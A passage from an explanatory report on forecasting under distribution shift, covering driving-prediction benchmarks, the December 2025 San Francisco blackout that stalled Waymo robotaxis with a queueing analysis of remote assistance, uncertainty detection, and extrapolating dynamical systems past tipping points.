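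MoFlow's results show that accuracy on familiar data doesn't guarantee accuracy on new data. After training on one of the five combinations of recordings, it had an average error of 17.27 pixels on the new dataset, compared with 16.28 for a rule that extends each pedestrian's current velocity with random variations. MoFlow was more accurate at the final point, however. TrajEvo's success with pedestrians doesn't show that evolved rules would work as well for traffic, because pedestrians choose their paths more freely than cars, which have to follow lanes.

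### Familiar parts in new combinations

A predictor can also encounter an unfamiliar situation in a city covered by its training data, because training can't cover every combination of circumstances. *LongComp* (Stoler, Francis and Oh, 2025) gave each road user in a set of Waymo recordings two labels, one for its own situation, such as speed, lane and distance to a stop sign, and one for the surrounding traffic, such as how fast another car is approaching and from which side. Clustering produced eleven situations of each kind for each type of road user, so each type has 121 possible combinations.

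In the closed-world test, both labels occur in the training data but never together. For example, the training data might include fast cars near a crossing and cars being cut off, but no fast car being cut off near a crossing. In the open-world test, at least one of the labels is missing from the training data. Compared with familiar combinations, errors for MTR, an established predictor, were 5.0% higher in the closed-world test and 14.7% higher in the open-world test. These increases are averages over minADE, minFDE and Brier-FDE.

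The held-out cases were about 20% harder in both tests, as measured by the errors of a simple extrapolation method. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't explain why the gap was almost three times as large in one test as in the other. MTR performed fairly well on new combinations of familiar parts, but much less well when one of the parts was new.

To improve on this, Stoler and colleagues added three layers of twelve small modules to MTR. A "gating" network weights each module based on both aspects of the situation. If some modules have learned about fast approaches and others about cars cutting in, the gate can combine them in a case that training never included. The team also trained the predictor to estimate how hard each case would be. The table gives minFDE in metres.

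| Test | Predictor | Familiar combinations | Unfamiliar combinations | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world | MTR | 4.63 | 4.99 | 8% |
| Closed-world | MTR with both additions | 4.41 | 4.84 | 10% |
| Open-world | MTR | 4.33 | 5.15 | 19% |
| Open-world | MTR with both additions | 4.28 | 5.01 | 17% |

Stoler and colleagues report that the average gaps fell to 2.8% in the closed-world test and 11.5% in the open-world test, but they measure these from the original MTR's errors on familiar data. The modified predictor also had lower errors on familiar data, by 4.0% and 1.2% respectively. Measured from those lower errors, its closed-world gap is about 7.2%, larger than the original 5.0%, and its open-world gap is about 12.8%. The added modules improved forecasts on both familiar and new data, but in the closed-world test, which they suit best, they helped familiar combinations more than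 new ones.

The modules alone also did little in the closed-world test. They reduced minFDE on unfamiliar combinations from 4.99 to 4.94 metres, while the difficulty estimate alone reduced it to 4.85. In the open-world test, the difficulty estimate alone slightly increased minFDE, and only the two together clearly reduced it.

### Changing one thing at a time

The roads, traffic and drivers all change at once in a new city, so a higher error there can't be traced to any one of them. *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral et al., 2026) instead divides about 45,000 Waymo scenes in several ways, each time holding out 15% that differ from the rest in one respect. All the scenes come from one dataset, so the sensors and map format stay the same.

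For the first shift, the researchers held out the scenes with the most background agents, which are road users that people had judged irrelevant to the self-driving car's decisions. They then deleted these agents from the test scenes, which should not change a good forecast for the car. For the second shift, they held out the scenes with the most potential for danger, and for the third, unusual road layouts. The table gives the change in minFDE from familiar to held-out scenes. The naive predictor is a small network that receives only the car's own past movement.

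| Predictor | Random split | Background agents | Danger | Road layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | +1.2% | +12.3% | +3.0% | −4.6% |
| AutoBot | −0.7% | +27.4% | +21.2% | +36.6% |
| SceneTransformer | +1.3% | +23.2% | +8.1% | +17.5% |
| Wayformer | +0.9% | +21.3% | +11.5% | +8.0% |
| MTR | +0.2% | +21.3% | +10.6% | +7.6% |
| Mean | +0.6% | +21.1% | +10.9% | +13.0% |

The naive predictor never receives data on other road users, so deleting them can't affect its forecasts. Its error still rose by 12.3%, so the cars in the crowded scenes moved in ways that were harder to forecast. A good part of the other predictors' increase may have the same cause. Testing every predictor on the same scenes with and without the background agents could separate the two effects.

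The held-out road layouts are mostly long, straight roads with few junctions. The naive predictor did better on them than on the scenes it trained on, but the other four predictors did worse. A simple situation can therefore still be unfamiliar to a predictor trained mainly on busy junctions.

In the dangerous scenes, minFDE rose less than in the other two shifts, but predicted paths came within 25 cm of another road user's recorded path about 26% more often. In the other two shifts, this happened 22% and 5% less often. An average distance can miss this kind of error, because a path that is wrong by one metre may stay in an empty lane or run into a cyclist.

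Percentage changes can also make a poor predictor look good. In the test with background agents, the naive predictor had the smallest percentage increase, but its minFDE was 12.8 metres, compared with 2.9 for Wayformer. Navarro and colleagues therefore score accuracy and stability separately, and the two rankings are nearly opposite. They trained each predictor only once for each division of the data, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

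### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that an agent that does well under a wide enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. In traffic recordings, for example, brake lights predict that a car will slow down. If a fault keeps the lights on all the time, they no longer predict slowing. An agent that forecasts well both with and without the fault has to treat the driver's use of the brake, rather than the lights, as the cause of slowing.

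The proof describes the environment as a set of variables connected by cause and effect. A shift is an intervention that changes how one variable behaves, or a random mixture of such interventions. The agent may use a different policy for each shift, so it needs to know which shift it faces. Its expected reward must stay within a small amount δ of the best possible under every shift in the set. The best policy must also depend on the environment, because if one policy were always best, the agent wouldn't need to learn anything. The agent's decision must not affect the other variables that determine its reward.

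One can see how the proof works by watching a passenger bet on whether a driver will let their car merge. Left alone, the driver yields with an unknown probability p. With probability q, however, a police officer orders her to yield. The total probability of yielding is

q + (1 − q) × p.

The passenger knows q and wins the same amount for a correct bet either way, so the best bet changes from "no" to "yes" when this total reaches 0.5. If a passenger who always bets optimally switches at q = 0.2, then 0.2 + 0.8p = 0.5, and we can infer from the bets that the yield rate p is 0.375. Richens and Everitt recover the whole causal model of the variables that affect the reward by considering enough interventions of this kind. The recovered model is exact if δ is zero, but if δ is small, its probabilities can be slightly wrong and weak causal links may be missing.

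The theorem doesn't show that causal training methods succeed, because it assumes an agent that is already robust and doesn't cover how to train one. Zong and colleagues' predictor learns to ignore half of its map features, but its training doesn't guarantee that the other half represents causes. Good results on two new datasets don't meet the theorem's condition either, since that condition covers a far wider range of interventions. A predictor could do well on both datasets because the new roads share a misleading pattern with the old ones.

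Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that someone with an accurate causal model can work out good policies for shifted environments. But recordings may not be enough to learn that model. If brake lights and slowing always occur together, recordings alone don't show whether the lights make the car slow down. Finding out requires an intervention, a case where the lights are faulty, or prior knowledge of how cars work.

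The theorem also applies only when the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment. It therefore covers forecasting recorded traffic, where a forecast can't change what the cars did, but not merging, where the car's movements affect whether the other driver yields.

### When the car's actions change the traffic

Every test so far in this section is open-loop. The recorded road users follow the same paths whatever the predictor outputs, so these tests can't show what would have happened if the self-driving car had acted differently. Suppose that in the recordings, the merging car always edges towards the next lane and the driver there then slows down. A predictor can get a perfect score by forecasting that the driver slows. But if the car relies on this forecast and waits for a gap before moving over, the driver may never slow down to open one.

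The opposite error can also occur. If drivers make room only for cars that start to move over, a predictor that ignores its own car's plan may forecast no gap. Yao notes that forecasting first and planning afterwards is known to produce overly cautious driving, and that researchers are increasingly working on methods that do both together.

In a closed-loop test, the car's actions affect what happens next. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) contains 100 pairs of such tests in CARLA, a driving simulator. The two routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one includes something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned driving systems fell by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. A hand-written program with full access to the simulator's data succeeded on 95.3% of these routes, so nearly all of them could be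 driven safely.

The drop depended on what the car had to do. For the four strongest systems, a score that combines success with driving quality fell by 7.2% when the car had to slow or stop for something that looked unfamiliar, by 33.6% when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, and by 53.6% when it needed a manoeuvre that was rare in training, such as waiting behind a road block.

PlanT 2.0 receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so poor vision doesn't explain its failures. It scored 100 at roadworks marked with a warning sign and traffic cones, but zero when only the sign remained. It had apparently learned to change lanes when it detected cones, much as MIRA had learned that cars boost at kickoff. Another test replaced an emergency vehicle that took the right of way with an ordinary car that did the same. PlanT 2.0 and another system, SimLingo, then collided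 more often, probably because they had learned that only emergency vehicles do this.

Fail2Drive tests whole driving systems, so one can't tell from a collision whether the forecast or the plan was wrong. Most of its changes are to objects and the appearance of road users, and few are to how other drivers respond to the car. Gerstenecker and colleagues caution that good results in CARLA don't establish that a system is safe on real roads, where people may respond differently from simulated traffic. The same paired design could test other drivers' reactions more directly by repeating a merge at the same place, first with simulated drivers who yield 90% of the time and then with drivers who yield 30% of the time, and recording both the forecasts and the outcomes. Even that test would involve only one self-driving car, whereas the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 affected many cars from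 the same fleet at once.

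## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025: a familiar event at an unfamiliar scale

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark across much of the city. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis there. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but many also stood still at junctions and in traffic lanes. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

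### From the first dark signals to the suspension

According to Smart Cities Dive, the utility PG&E said the outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later, with about 130,000 customers affected. Some traffic signals had already failed by noon. Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses robotaxi services, that its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first hours.

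A Waymo car that is unsure whether to cross can ask a remote assistant for confirmation, and it waits until the answer arrives. Waymo introduced these confirmations as a precaution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers began to take longer. Waymo's first detailed explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, describes a "concentrated spike" that created a backlog. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to park or return to their depots. It resumed service on Sunday, except in areas that still had no power.

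City records show that some of the trouble began earlier and lasted longer. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that the first firefighters to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., had to spend time moving a Waymo car that was blocking traffic. Another car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The agency counted 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. This may be partly because cars heading to a depot still had to cross dark junctions.

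Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as traffic jams, so one can't calculate from these figures how often the cars failed at dark signals.

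The public record does not show whether a learned predictor made an error. A car may have requested help because it couldn't detect whether the signal was dark, couldn't forecast what the other drivers would do, or had to follow a fixed rule that required confirmation however good its forecast was. Waymo's filing doesn't separate these cases. Experts quoted in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* suspected lost mobile phone coverage, but they spoke before Waymo mentioned the backlog. Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of self-driving cars, saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

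### Why a rule for one car was not enough for the fleet

How long a car waits for confirmation from the remote staff depends on how many other cars are requesting it. On an ordinary day, the staff reliably answer quickly. But all the cars run much the same software, so a condition that makes one car request confirmation more often is likely to affect hundreds of others the same way. On 20 December, the actions of individual cars were familiar but combined into a joint action of the fleet that was not.

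A hypothetical queue, with numbers that are not Waymo's, shows how little has to change. Suppose a company has 800 cars, each of which asks for confirmation three times an hour. Its staff receive 40 requests a minute on average and can clear 60. If the cars ask independently, the number of requests per minute has a standard deviation of about six, so it rarely exceeds 60 and no lasting backlog forms.

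Then the signals go dark, and each car sends 6.75 requests an hour, so staff receive 90 a minute. The backlog grows by 30 a minute. At that rate, 900 requests would be waiting after half an hour, and a new one would wait 15 minutes for an answer. If the rate then fell back to 40 requests a minute, staff would need another 45 minutes to clear the backlog.

With only 800 cars, the backlog can't actually reach 900, because a car that is waiting doesn't arrive at another junction and ask again. Let N be the number of cars, r the number of requests a minute from each moving car, and c the number that staff can clear in a minute. The number of waiting cars W stops growing when

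(N − W) × r = c, or W = N − c/r.

Here r is 0.1125 and c is 60, so c/r is about 533. The backlog levels off with 267 cars waiting, a third of the fleet, and each request takes about four and a half minutes. If the company doubled its fleet to 1,600 but kept the same staff, still only 533 cars could be moving at any moment, and 1,067 would be waiting. Every car beyond the first 533 adds one stopped car to the streets. With fewer than 533 cars, the same outage would cause no lasting backlog, so a company that tested the procedure with a few hundred cars would have good reason to think it worked.

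The formula also treats r as fixed, but a stopped car can block a junction and cause the cars behind it to ask for help too. If congestion doubles r, the number of cars that can move halves to 267. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that some robotaxis in pictures of the outage were blocking other robotaxis. Answering the car at the back of such a line does nothing until the car at the front moves. Smith suggests, and labels as speculation, that badly managed requests could cause much longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

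Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. Waymo later told city supervisors that the surge in assistance requests had also slowed the hotline. The surge therefore delayed the dispatchers who could have told Waymo where its cars were doing the most harm.

### What Waymo and the regulators changed

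By the end of January 2026, Waymo had added an internal alert for sudden increases in cars' requests for remote assistance at dark traffic signals. It had also built a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they ask for help less often. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told a city hearing in March that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote assistance at dark signals, according to *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026).

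In the hypothetical fleet, marking the region reduces r. If r falls back to three requests an hour, the backlog never forms. But all the cars now rely on one message, and a mistake in it could lead every car in the region to misjudge a junction in the same way, whereas without the message each car would make such mistakes independently.

The number of staff also matters. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, called for rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules in April. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer first responders within 30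 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert.

Three days later, Waymo cars were again part of a large traffic jam, this time around the Fourth of July fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that the mayor wrote to the state that its rules still didn't adequately cover major incidents. The fireworks drew more than 100,000 people, and some cars ran out of power in the traffic, so the jam is little evidence of whether Waymo had fixed the problem with dark signals. But it suggests that fixing one cause of simultaneous stops leaves others in place.

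None of these measures included a finding on why the cars stopped in December. The CPUC's September draft ruling, *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers topics such as exemptions, permits and airports, and its table of contents has no entry on the outage. A state law described in Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* will require companies to tell local authorities where their cars are during a system-wide failure, but only from July 2028.

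### Recognising an unfamiliar situation

A car could also try to detect for itself that its forecasts have become unreliable, for example from disagreement among several models. If K models predict positions x_1 to x_K with mean m, the disagreement is

u = [(x_1 − m)² + … + (x_K − m)²] / K.

If five models predict that an oncoming car will be 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 metres further on in two seconds, u, the variance of their predictions, is 0.4. At a junction unlike any in training, they might predict 0, 5, 12, 20 and 23 metres, and u would be about 76. The self-driving car can slow down or ask for help whenever u exceeds a threshold set on familiar data. But u stays low when all the models are wrong in the same way, as they were about the yield rate in the new town.

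A single world model can also measure its own surprise. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues, in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, used DreamerV3, a model that makes two estimates of the current situation z. The first, p(z), uses only the past. The second, q(z), also uses what the sensors have just measured. Surprise is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them,

Σ_z q(z) × ln[q(z) / p(z)],

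which is zero when the new measurement changes nothing.

Suppose a model gives a 1% probability that the next signal is dark, and the camera image raises this to 95%. The surprise is about 4.2. After a dozen dark junctions, the model might already give a 90% probability that the next signal is dark, and the same image would produce a surprise of only 0.02. In a car with such a model, the surprise would have been highest when the first signals failed and very low at 5 p.m., when the backlog formed.

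Zollicoffer and colleagues designed their method to handle faulty sensors. When surprise is unusually high, the agent looks for the combination of sensors that gives the lowest surprise and ignores the rest. In the driving simulator CARLA, the team disturbed up to five sensors at once with glare, noise, delays and other faults, always leaving at least one intact. The agent kept earning high rewards as more sensors failed. When the test added random noise to the images, the agent did about as well as one trained on images with that kind of noise.

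An agent with only one camera can't switch to another sensor. For this case, the team measured how badly the model reconstructs the camera image and set a limit on that error at five standard deviations above the average for normal driving. If an image's error exceeds the limit, the agent tries to clean up the image and checks it again. If that fails, it ignores the image and acts on the model's own prediction until a usable image arrives. On a four-lane road in CARLA, this method scored higher than the alternatives under every kind of disturbance tested. The team also corrupted videos of a robot pouring and gave them to Cosmos Predict 2.5, a video-generation model. The same kind of filtering raised an average quality score for its output from 0.755 to 0.810. That score measures how good the video looks, so it isn't evidence that the method improves driving.

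These tests changed what the agent sees but not how other road users behave. A strange image can also be accurate. If the street really is flooded, an agent that rejects the image and relies on its own prediction will drive as if the street were dry. As in any rollout, its prediction errors can grow until it accepts another image. Zollicoffer and colleagues note that the agent could switch to a cautious policy, such as pulling over, while it is rejecting its inputs.

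Both scores can miss drivers who look the same but behave differently. A car can detect these from the errors of its trajectory predictor. A standard method from quality control adds up errors that are larger than usual. Let e_t be the error of forecast t and k a tolerance. The running total is

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + e_t − k),

and the car raises an alarm when S_t passes a limit.

Suppose forecasts are normally off by one metre, k is 1.5 metres and the limit is 5 metres. A single error of four metres raises the total to 2.5, and five normal forecasts bring it back to zero. If drivers change their habits and the errors settle at 2.5 metres, the total rises by one each time and passes the limit at the sixth forecast. The alarm comes only after several bad forecasts, any of which might have caused a collision. It can also be false, because larger errors may only mean that the street is busier.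 In the CONTROLLEDSHIFTS tests, errors rose in crowded scenes even for a predictor that ignored all other road users.

### When every car falls back at once

A car in the hypothetical fleet can't detect the blackout's effect on the queue from its own requests. It normally sends one request every 20 minutes and sends about two during the blackout, a difference that could easily be chance. The company can detect the change from one minute of data, because 90 requests across the fleet are almost eight standard deviations above the usual 40. Waymo's new alert monitors for this kind of change. In December, almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

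Designers must also decide what the cars should do once they detect the change. A single car that is unsure can reasonably stop, because the rest of the traffic can usually go around it. But if every car's detector has the same threshold and a shared event pushes them all over it, hundreds may stop together, and a more sensitive detector makes this more likely. The fallback therefore has to be safe when many cars use it at once. Cars could leave the traffic lane before asking for help, or return to the depot in groups, as Waymo says it eventually had them do. Smith has long argued for a minimum standard for the state in which a car waits. If a car pauses in a live lane where a human driver wouldn't, he would arguably no longer class it as level 4, the category for cars that don't need a person to take over.

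A company can also take cars off the road before trouble starts. When storms flooded Bay Area streets in November 2026, Waymo said it had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet in advance, according to The Machine Record's incident register entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. At least two cars still got stuck before the company paused the service. This precaution requires a forecast, so Waymo could not use it to reduce N before a substation fire.

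### Generating rare scenes

Another approach is to train the driving software on simulated blackouts, because a company can't wait for enough real ones. A world model that generates camera images can produce a dark junction in heavy rain, with or without a police officer directing traffic. Waymo introduced a world model for generating driving scenes in 2026. A company can demonstrate that its scenes look realistic, but testing whether training on them makes the cars safer would require comparing how the cars handle real outages before and after that training. The city could check the result independently if it had the number, length and location of all stops, which SFMTA has asked regulators to make public.

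Generated scenes can also repeat patterns from their training data, as when MIRA's ball rolled towards a goal by itself. If nearly all the recorded drivers had working signals, the generated drivers at a junction where the signals are out may take turns more or less politely than real drivers do after five hours of gridlock. Software trained against them would then learn to expect the wrong behaviour, and better images wouldn't correct this.

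Even a perfect simulation of one car at one junction would have missed the backlog, because the test would normally answer the car's request within seconds. The simulation also has to include the other Waymo cars, the remote staff and the hotline. In October 2025, Smith and the law professor Matthew Wansley proposed that regulators require companies to take part in simulated emergencies. SFMTA asks for tabletop exercises and, where a city wants them, exercises on real roads. The queue formula is enough for a first estimate, but it requires the number of remote assistants per car, which Waymo declined to give the supervisors in March.

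## Tipping points: forecasting a regime that never occurred in the data

In the hypothetical robotaxi fleet, a lasting backlog forms only when requests arrive faster than staff can answer them, so a model trained on ordinary days has data only from below that threshold. Epidemics also have a threshold, and the standard epidemic model is simple enough to show what information a forecaster needs to predict behavior beyond it.

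### Predicting growth from outbreaks that declined

The SIR model, which Kermack and McKendrick published in 1927, divides a population of N people into S who are susceptible, I who are infected and R who have recovered and are immune. While nearly everyone is susceptible, each infected person infects b others a day on average. Infected people recover at a rate of g a day. The number of infected people therefore changes at the rate

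dI/dt = b × (S/N) × I − g × I.

Early in an outbreak S/N is close to 1, so infections grow at the rate b − g. The infection rate b is a control parameter, and the tipping point is at b = g.

Suppose g is 0.2. With b = 0.15, infections fall by about 5% a day. With b = 0.3, they grow at a rate of 0.1 a day and double in about 7 days (ln 2 / 0.1). In a city of a million people with 100 initial infections, the outbreak infects about 400 people in total if b = 0.15 and about 583,000 if b = 0.3.

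Suppose a forecaster has records of three outbreaks that all declined, with b at 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15. If the records don't include b, the forecaster can only conclude that infections fall by between 5% and 10% a day. If they do, the growth rates are −0.10, −0.08 and −0.05 respectively. The line b − 0.2 passes through all three points and gives a growth rate of +0.10 at b = 0.3. But a curve that follows the line up to b = 0.15 and then stays at −0.05 fits the records equally well. The forecaster needs a reason to prefer the line, such as knowing that b multiplies the number of infected people.

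Even the line predicts only the start of the new regime. At a growth rate of 0.1 a day, 100 infections become 2.2 million after 100 days, in a city of one million. Growth really stops when S/N falls to g/b, which is two thirds here. The declining outbreaks infected at most 0.04% of the city, so their records contain almost no evidence that S matters. A part of the equation that hardly affected the old data can dominate the new regime. (The calculation also leaves out people's reactions to the epidemic, which the next section covers.)

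### Attractors, basins and bifurcations

An attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from anywhere nearby and then doesn't leave. It can be a fixed point, where nothing changes, or a cycle that repeats forever. On a chaotic attractor, the system keeps moving without repeating itself, and tiny differences between starting points grow exponentially. The starting states that lead to an attractor form its basin.

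A variant of the epidemic model, in which people can catch the disease again as soon as they recover, has simple attractors. Everyone who isn't infected is susceptible, so

dI/dt = b × (1 − I/N) × I − g × I.

With b = 0.15, the only attractor is I = 0. With b = 0.3, any small outbreak grows until b × (1 − I/N) equals g, when a third of the population is infected. The disease-free state is still an equilibrium, but a single case moves the system away from it. Mathematicians call a qualitative change in a system's behaviour as a parameter varies a bifurcation.

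A system can also tip without crossing a bifurcation. In *Position*, a paper on forecasting from time series, Durstewitz, Hemmer and colleagues (2026) describe how noise can push a system from one basin into another while the parameters stay the same. A system can also tip when conditions change too fast for it to keep up with its moving attractor. Knowing exactly where the bifurcation lies may not be enough to predict these two kinds of tipping.

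### When data from one basin are enough

Dynamical systems reconstruction means using recordings of a system to learn a model that reproduces its long-run behaviour as well as its next few steps. In *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) studied when such a model can be accurate for states absent from its training data, focusing on systems with several coexisting attractors.

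The equation dx/dt = x − x³ is a small example. From any positive starting point x settles at 1, and from any negative one it settles at −1. Suppose the only recording starts at 0.2 and approaches 1. If the learner knows that the right-hand side has the form

c_0 + c_1 x + c_2 x² + c_3 x³,

then four different points from the recording determine all four coefficients. The learner finds the correct equation and, with it, the attractor at −1. A more flexible learner could also settle on x − x³ for positive x and simply x for negative x. The two pieces join smoothly at zero and fit the recording perfectly, but from a negative start this model runs off towards minus infinity. More recordings with positive x would never reveal the mistake.

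Göring and colleagues prove that this holds much more generally. Some methods, such as SINDy, build an equation from a fixed library of terms. If the library contains the right terms, one trajectory from one basin normally determines the equation everywhere. The exception is a trajectory that satisfies an algebraic equation. On the circle x² + y² = 1, for example, x² + y² − 1 is always zero, so adding any multiple of it to the model doesn't change the fit. Declining outbreaks come close to this exception because S stays close to N. The infection and recovery terms are then both nearly proportional to I, so infection counts alone determine little more than b − g.

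For methods that can represent any smooth system, they prove that infinitely many models are perfect in the training basin and wrong elsewhere by at least some fixed amount. One of their error measures is the share of starting states for which the model gets the long-run behaviour wrong. A model that misses an attractor is wrong for every starting state in that attractor's basin, so if the basin takes up half the state space, the error is at least 0.5, however accurate the model is in the other half.

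Their experiments used the Duffing system, which behaves like a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys. They trained three widely used general-purpose methods 50 times each on four trajectories from one valley. The models reproduced that valley but not the other one, and adding data from the same valley didn't help. SINDy recovered both valleys if its library contained the cubic term in the Duffing equations, but not otherwise.

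The general-purpose models can represent two valleys, since they learn both when trained on data from both. But training on data from one valley favours models with only one. Göring and colleagues took 20 networks that had learned both valleys and retrained each of them 20 times on data from one. The error in the other valley rose about twentyfold, while the error in the retrained valley stayed much the same. A network with both valleys sits at a saddle point of the training error, and the error can decrease in more directions from there once the second valley's data are removed. New networks are also biased towards a single valley before training. With the small random weights that engineers normally use, all the recurrent networks they examined started with a single fixed point. Larger weights produced richer behaviour but made training almost impossible.

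Shared environments often have several stable states too. If a StarCraft team always attacks the leftmost enemy first, recordings of its games contain no evidence that attacking the rightmost first would be just as stable.

### Learning a family of systems

Data collected at several values of a control parameter show a forecaster how the system changes with that parameter, which data from a single basin do not. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same research group, uses this relationship to predict behaviour beyond a tipping point.

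They build on earlier models that use one network for a whole family of systems. The weights for system j are

θ_j = θ_c + l_j × θ_v.

All the systems share θ_c and θ_v, and only the feature l_j, often a single number, is specific to system j. Training learns the shared weights and the features together from recorded trajectories. The early phase of an outbreak needs only one weight, θ_j, in the equation dI/dt = θ_j × I. With θ_c = −0.2, θ_v = 1 and l_j equal to the infection rate b, this equation fits every outbreak. Earlier studies found that learned features often correspond to the true control parameter, even though the network never receives it.

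One should then be able to change the feature and predict the behaviour of a system that nobody has recorded. In practice, these models still needed data from the new regime. Trede and colleagues trace the failures to three differences between the networks and typical physical systems.

A control parameter usually acts in only a few places. In the Lorenz system, a three-variable simplification of atmospheric convection, the parameter ρ affects only one entry of the Jacobian, the table of how each variable's rate of change responds to each variable. In the network, the feature can change every weight, which gives it connections that the real parameter doesn't have. Training leaves some of these extra connections poorly determined, and their effect grows in proportion to the feature. An error too small to notice in the training range can therefore become large enough outside it to make a disturbance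 grow when it should die away. The model then predicts a bifurcation that doesn't exist.

Trede and colleagues add a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values in θ_v to the training error. This shrinks connections towards zero if they don't improve the fit. They also restrict θ_v to a product of two smaller matrices, which gives it fewer free parameters. They don't penalise θ_c, because it isn't multiplied by the feature.

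**Position tied to stability.** In a model with one variable z and the equation dz/dt = Wz + h, the weight W determines how fast disturbances grow or shrink, and h only shifts the fixed point. If both depend on the same feature, the fixed point is at

z* = −(h_c + l × h_v) / (W_c + l × W_v).

As l grows, z* levels off at −h_v/W_v. But the fixed points of the Lorenz system, at x = ±√(8(ρ − 1)/3), keep moving outwards, from 7.6 at ρ = 22.5 to 9.5 at ρ = 35. A model with one feature can't match both this movement and the changing stability far outside its training range. With "feature splitting", one feature controls the weights that affect the Jacobian and another controls those that only shift the system. Giving the old model two unrestricted features isn't enough, since both can then act through unneeded connections.

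**Time steps.** Many networks predict the state one time step ahead instead of its rate of change. Over a step of length Δt, early infections grow by a factor of

e^((b − g)Δt) = 1 + (b − g)Δt + ½((b − g)Δt)² + …

This is a curve in b, but the network's weights change linearly with its feature. In the outbreaks with b = 0.10 and b = 0.15, infections fall to 0.50 and 0.70 of their previous level with each weekly step. A straight line through these two points puts the tipping point at b = 0.22 instead of 0.2 and predicts weekly growth of 33% at b = 0.3, where the true figure is 101%. With daily steps, the same method predicts 83% a week. In a model with one variable, a curved relation between b and the feature could correct this. With several variables it generally can't, because the missing squared term changes the Jacobian in a different pattern from the linear term.

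### How far the extrapolation can go

Neither sparser connections nor feature splitting removes the error from time steps, but Trede and colleagues estimate its size from the trained network. The network's Jacobian for one step is J_0 + l × J_1. Its leading error is about

R(l) = ½(J_0 − 1 + l × J_1)²,

where 1 stands for the identity matrix if there are several variables. The reliable range consists of all features for which the size of R(l) stays below a chosen tolerance.

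For early infections this becomes ½((b − g)Δt)². With g = 0.2 and a tolerance of 0.01, |b − 0.2| × Δt must not exceed 0.141. Daily steps allow b up to 0.34, so the outbreak with b = 0.3 is within range. Weekly steps allow only values of b between 0.18 and 0.22.

The weekly range excludes even the training outbreaks, although a network can fit those well. The bound measures how much the squared term contributes, not how far the model is from its data. It also assumes the network has learned the linear part correctly, so it can't detect unneeded connections or a missing term such as S/N. The reported experiments don't test whether forecasts are accurate within the range and fail outside it. Neural ODEs, which learn rates of change, avoid the time-step error and don't need this bound.

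### What the changes achieved

Trede and colleagues tested their changes on two systems, each time against the same type of network without the changes. They measured error as the average distance the predicted highs and lows of one variable would have to move to match the true ones. They report these errors only as curves showing medians over ten trained networks, so the clearest results are about which kinds of behaviour the networks got right.

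The Lorenz networks were trained on 16 values of ρ between 5 and 22.5, where every trajectory settles at one of two fixed points. Both fixed points become unstable at about 24.74, above which the system is chaotic. The neural ODE with sparse connections and the unrestricted one did about equally well in the training range. The unrestricted network failed at the transition to chaos, while the sparse one stayed close to the true system well beyond it. In a version with time steps, the unrestricted network settled at a fixed point at ρ = 29, and the sparse one reproduced the chaotic attractor.

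The second test used the Selkov model of sugar metabolism, whose control parameter is a constant inflow. The training inflows were between 0.8 and 1.1, where the system settles at a fixed point. According to the equations, it oscillates at inflows between about 0.42 and 0.79. Networks with feature splitting predicted both the start of the oscillations and the return to a fixed point at lower inflows. Networks with one or two ordinary features had much larger errors.

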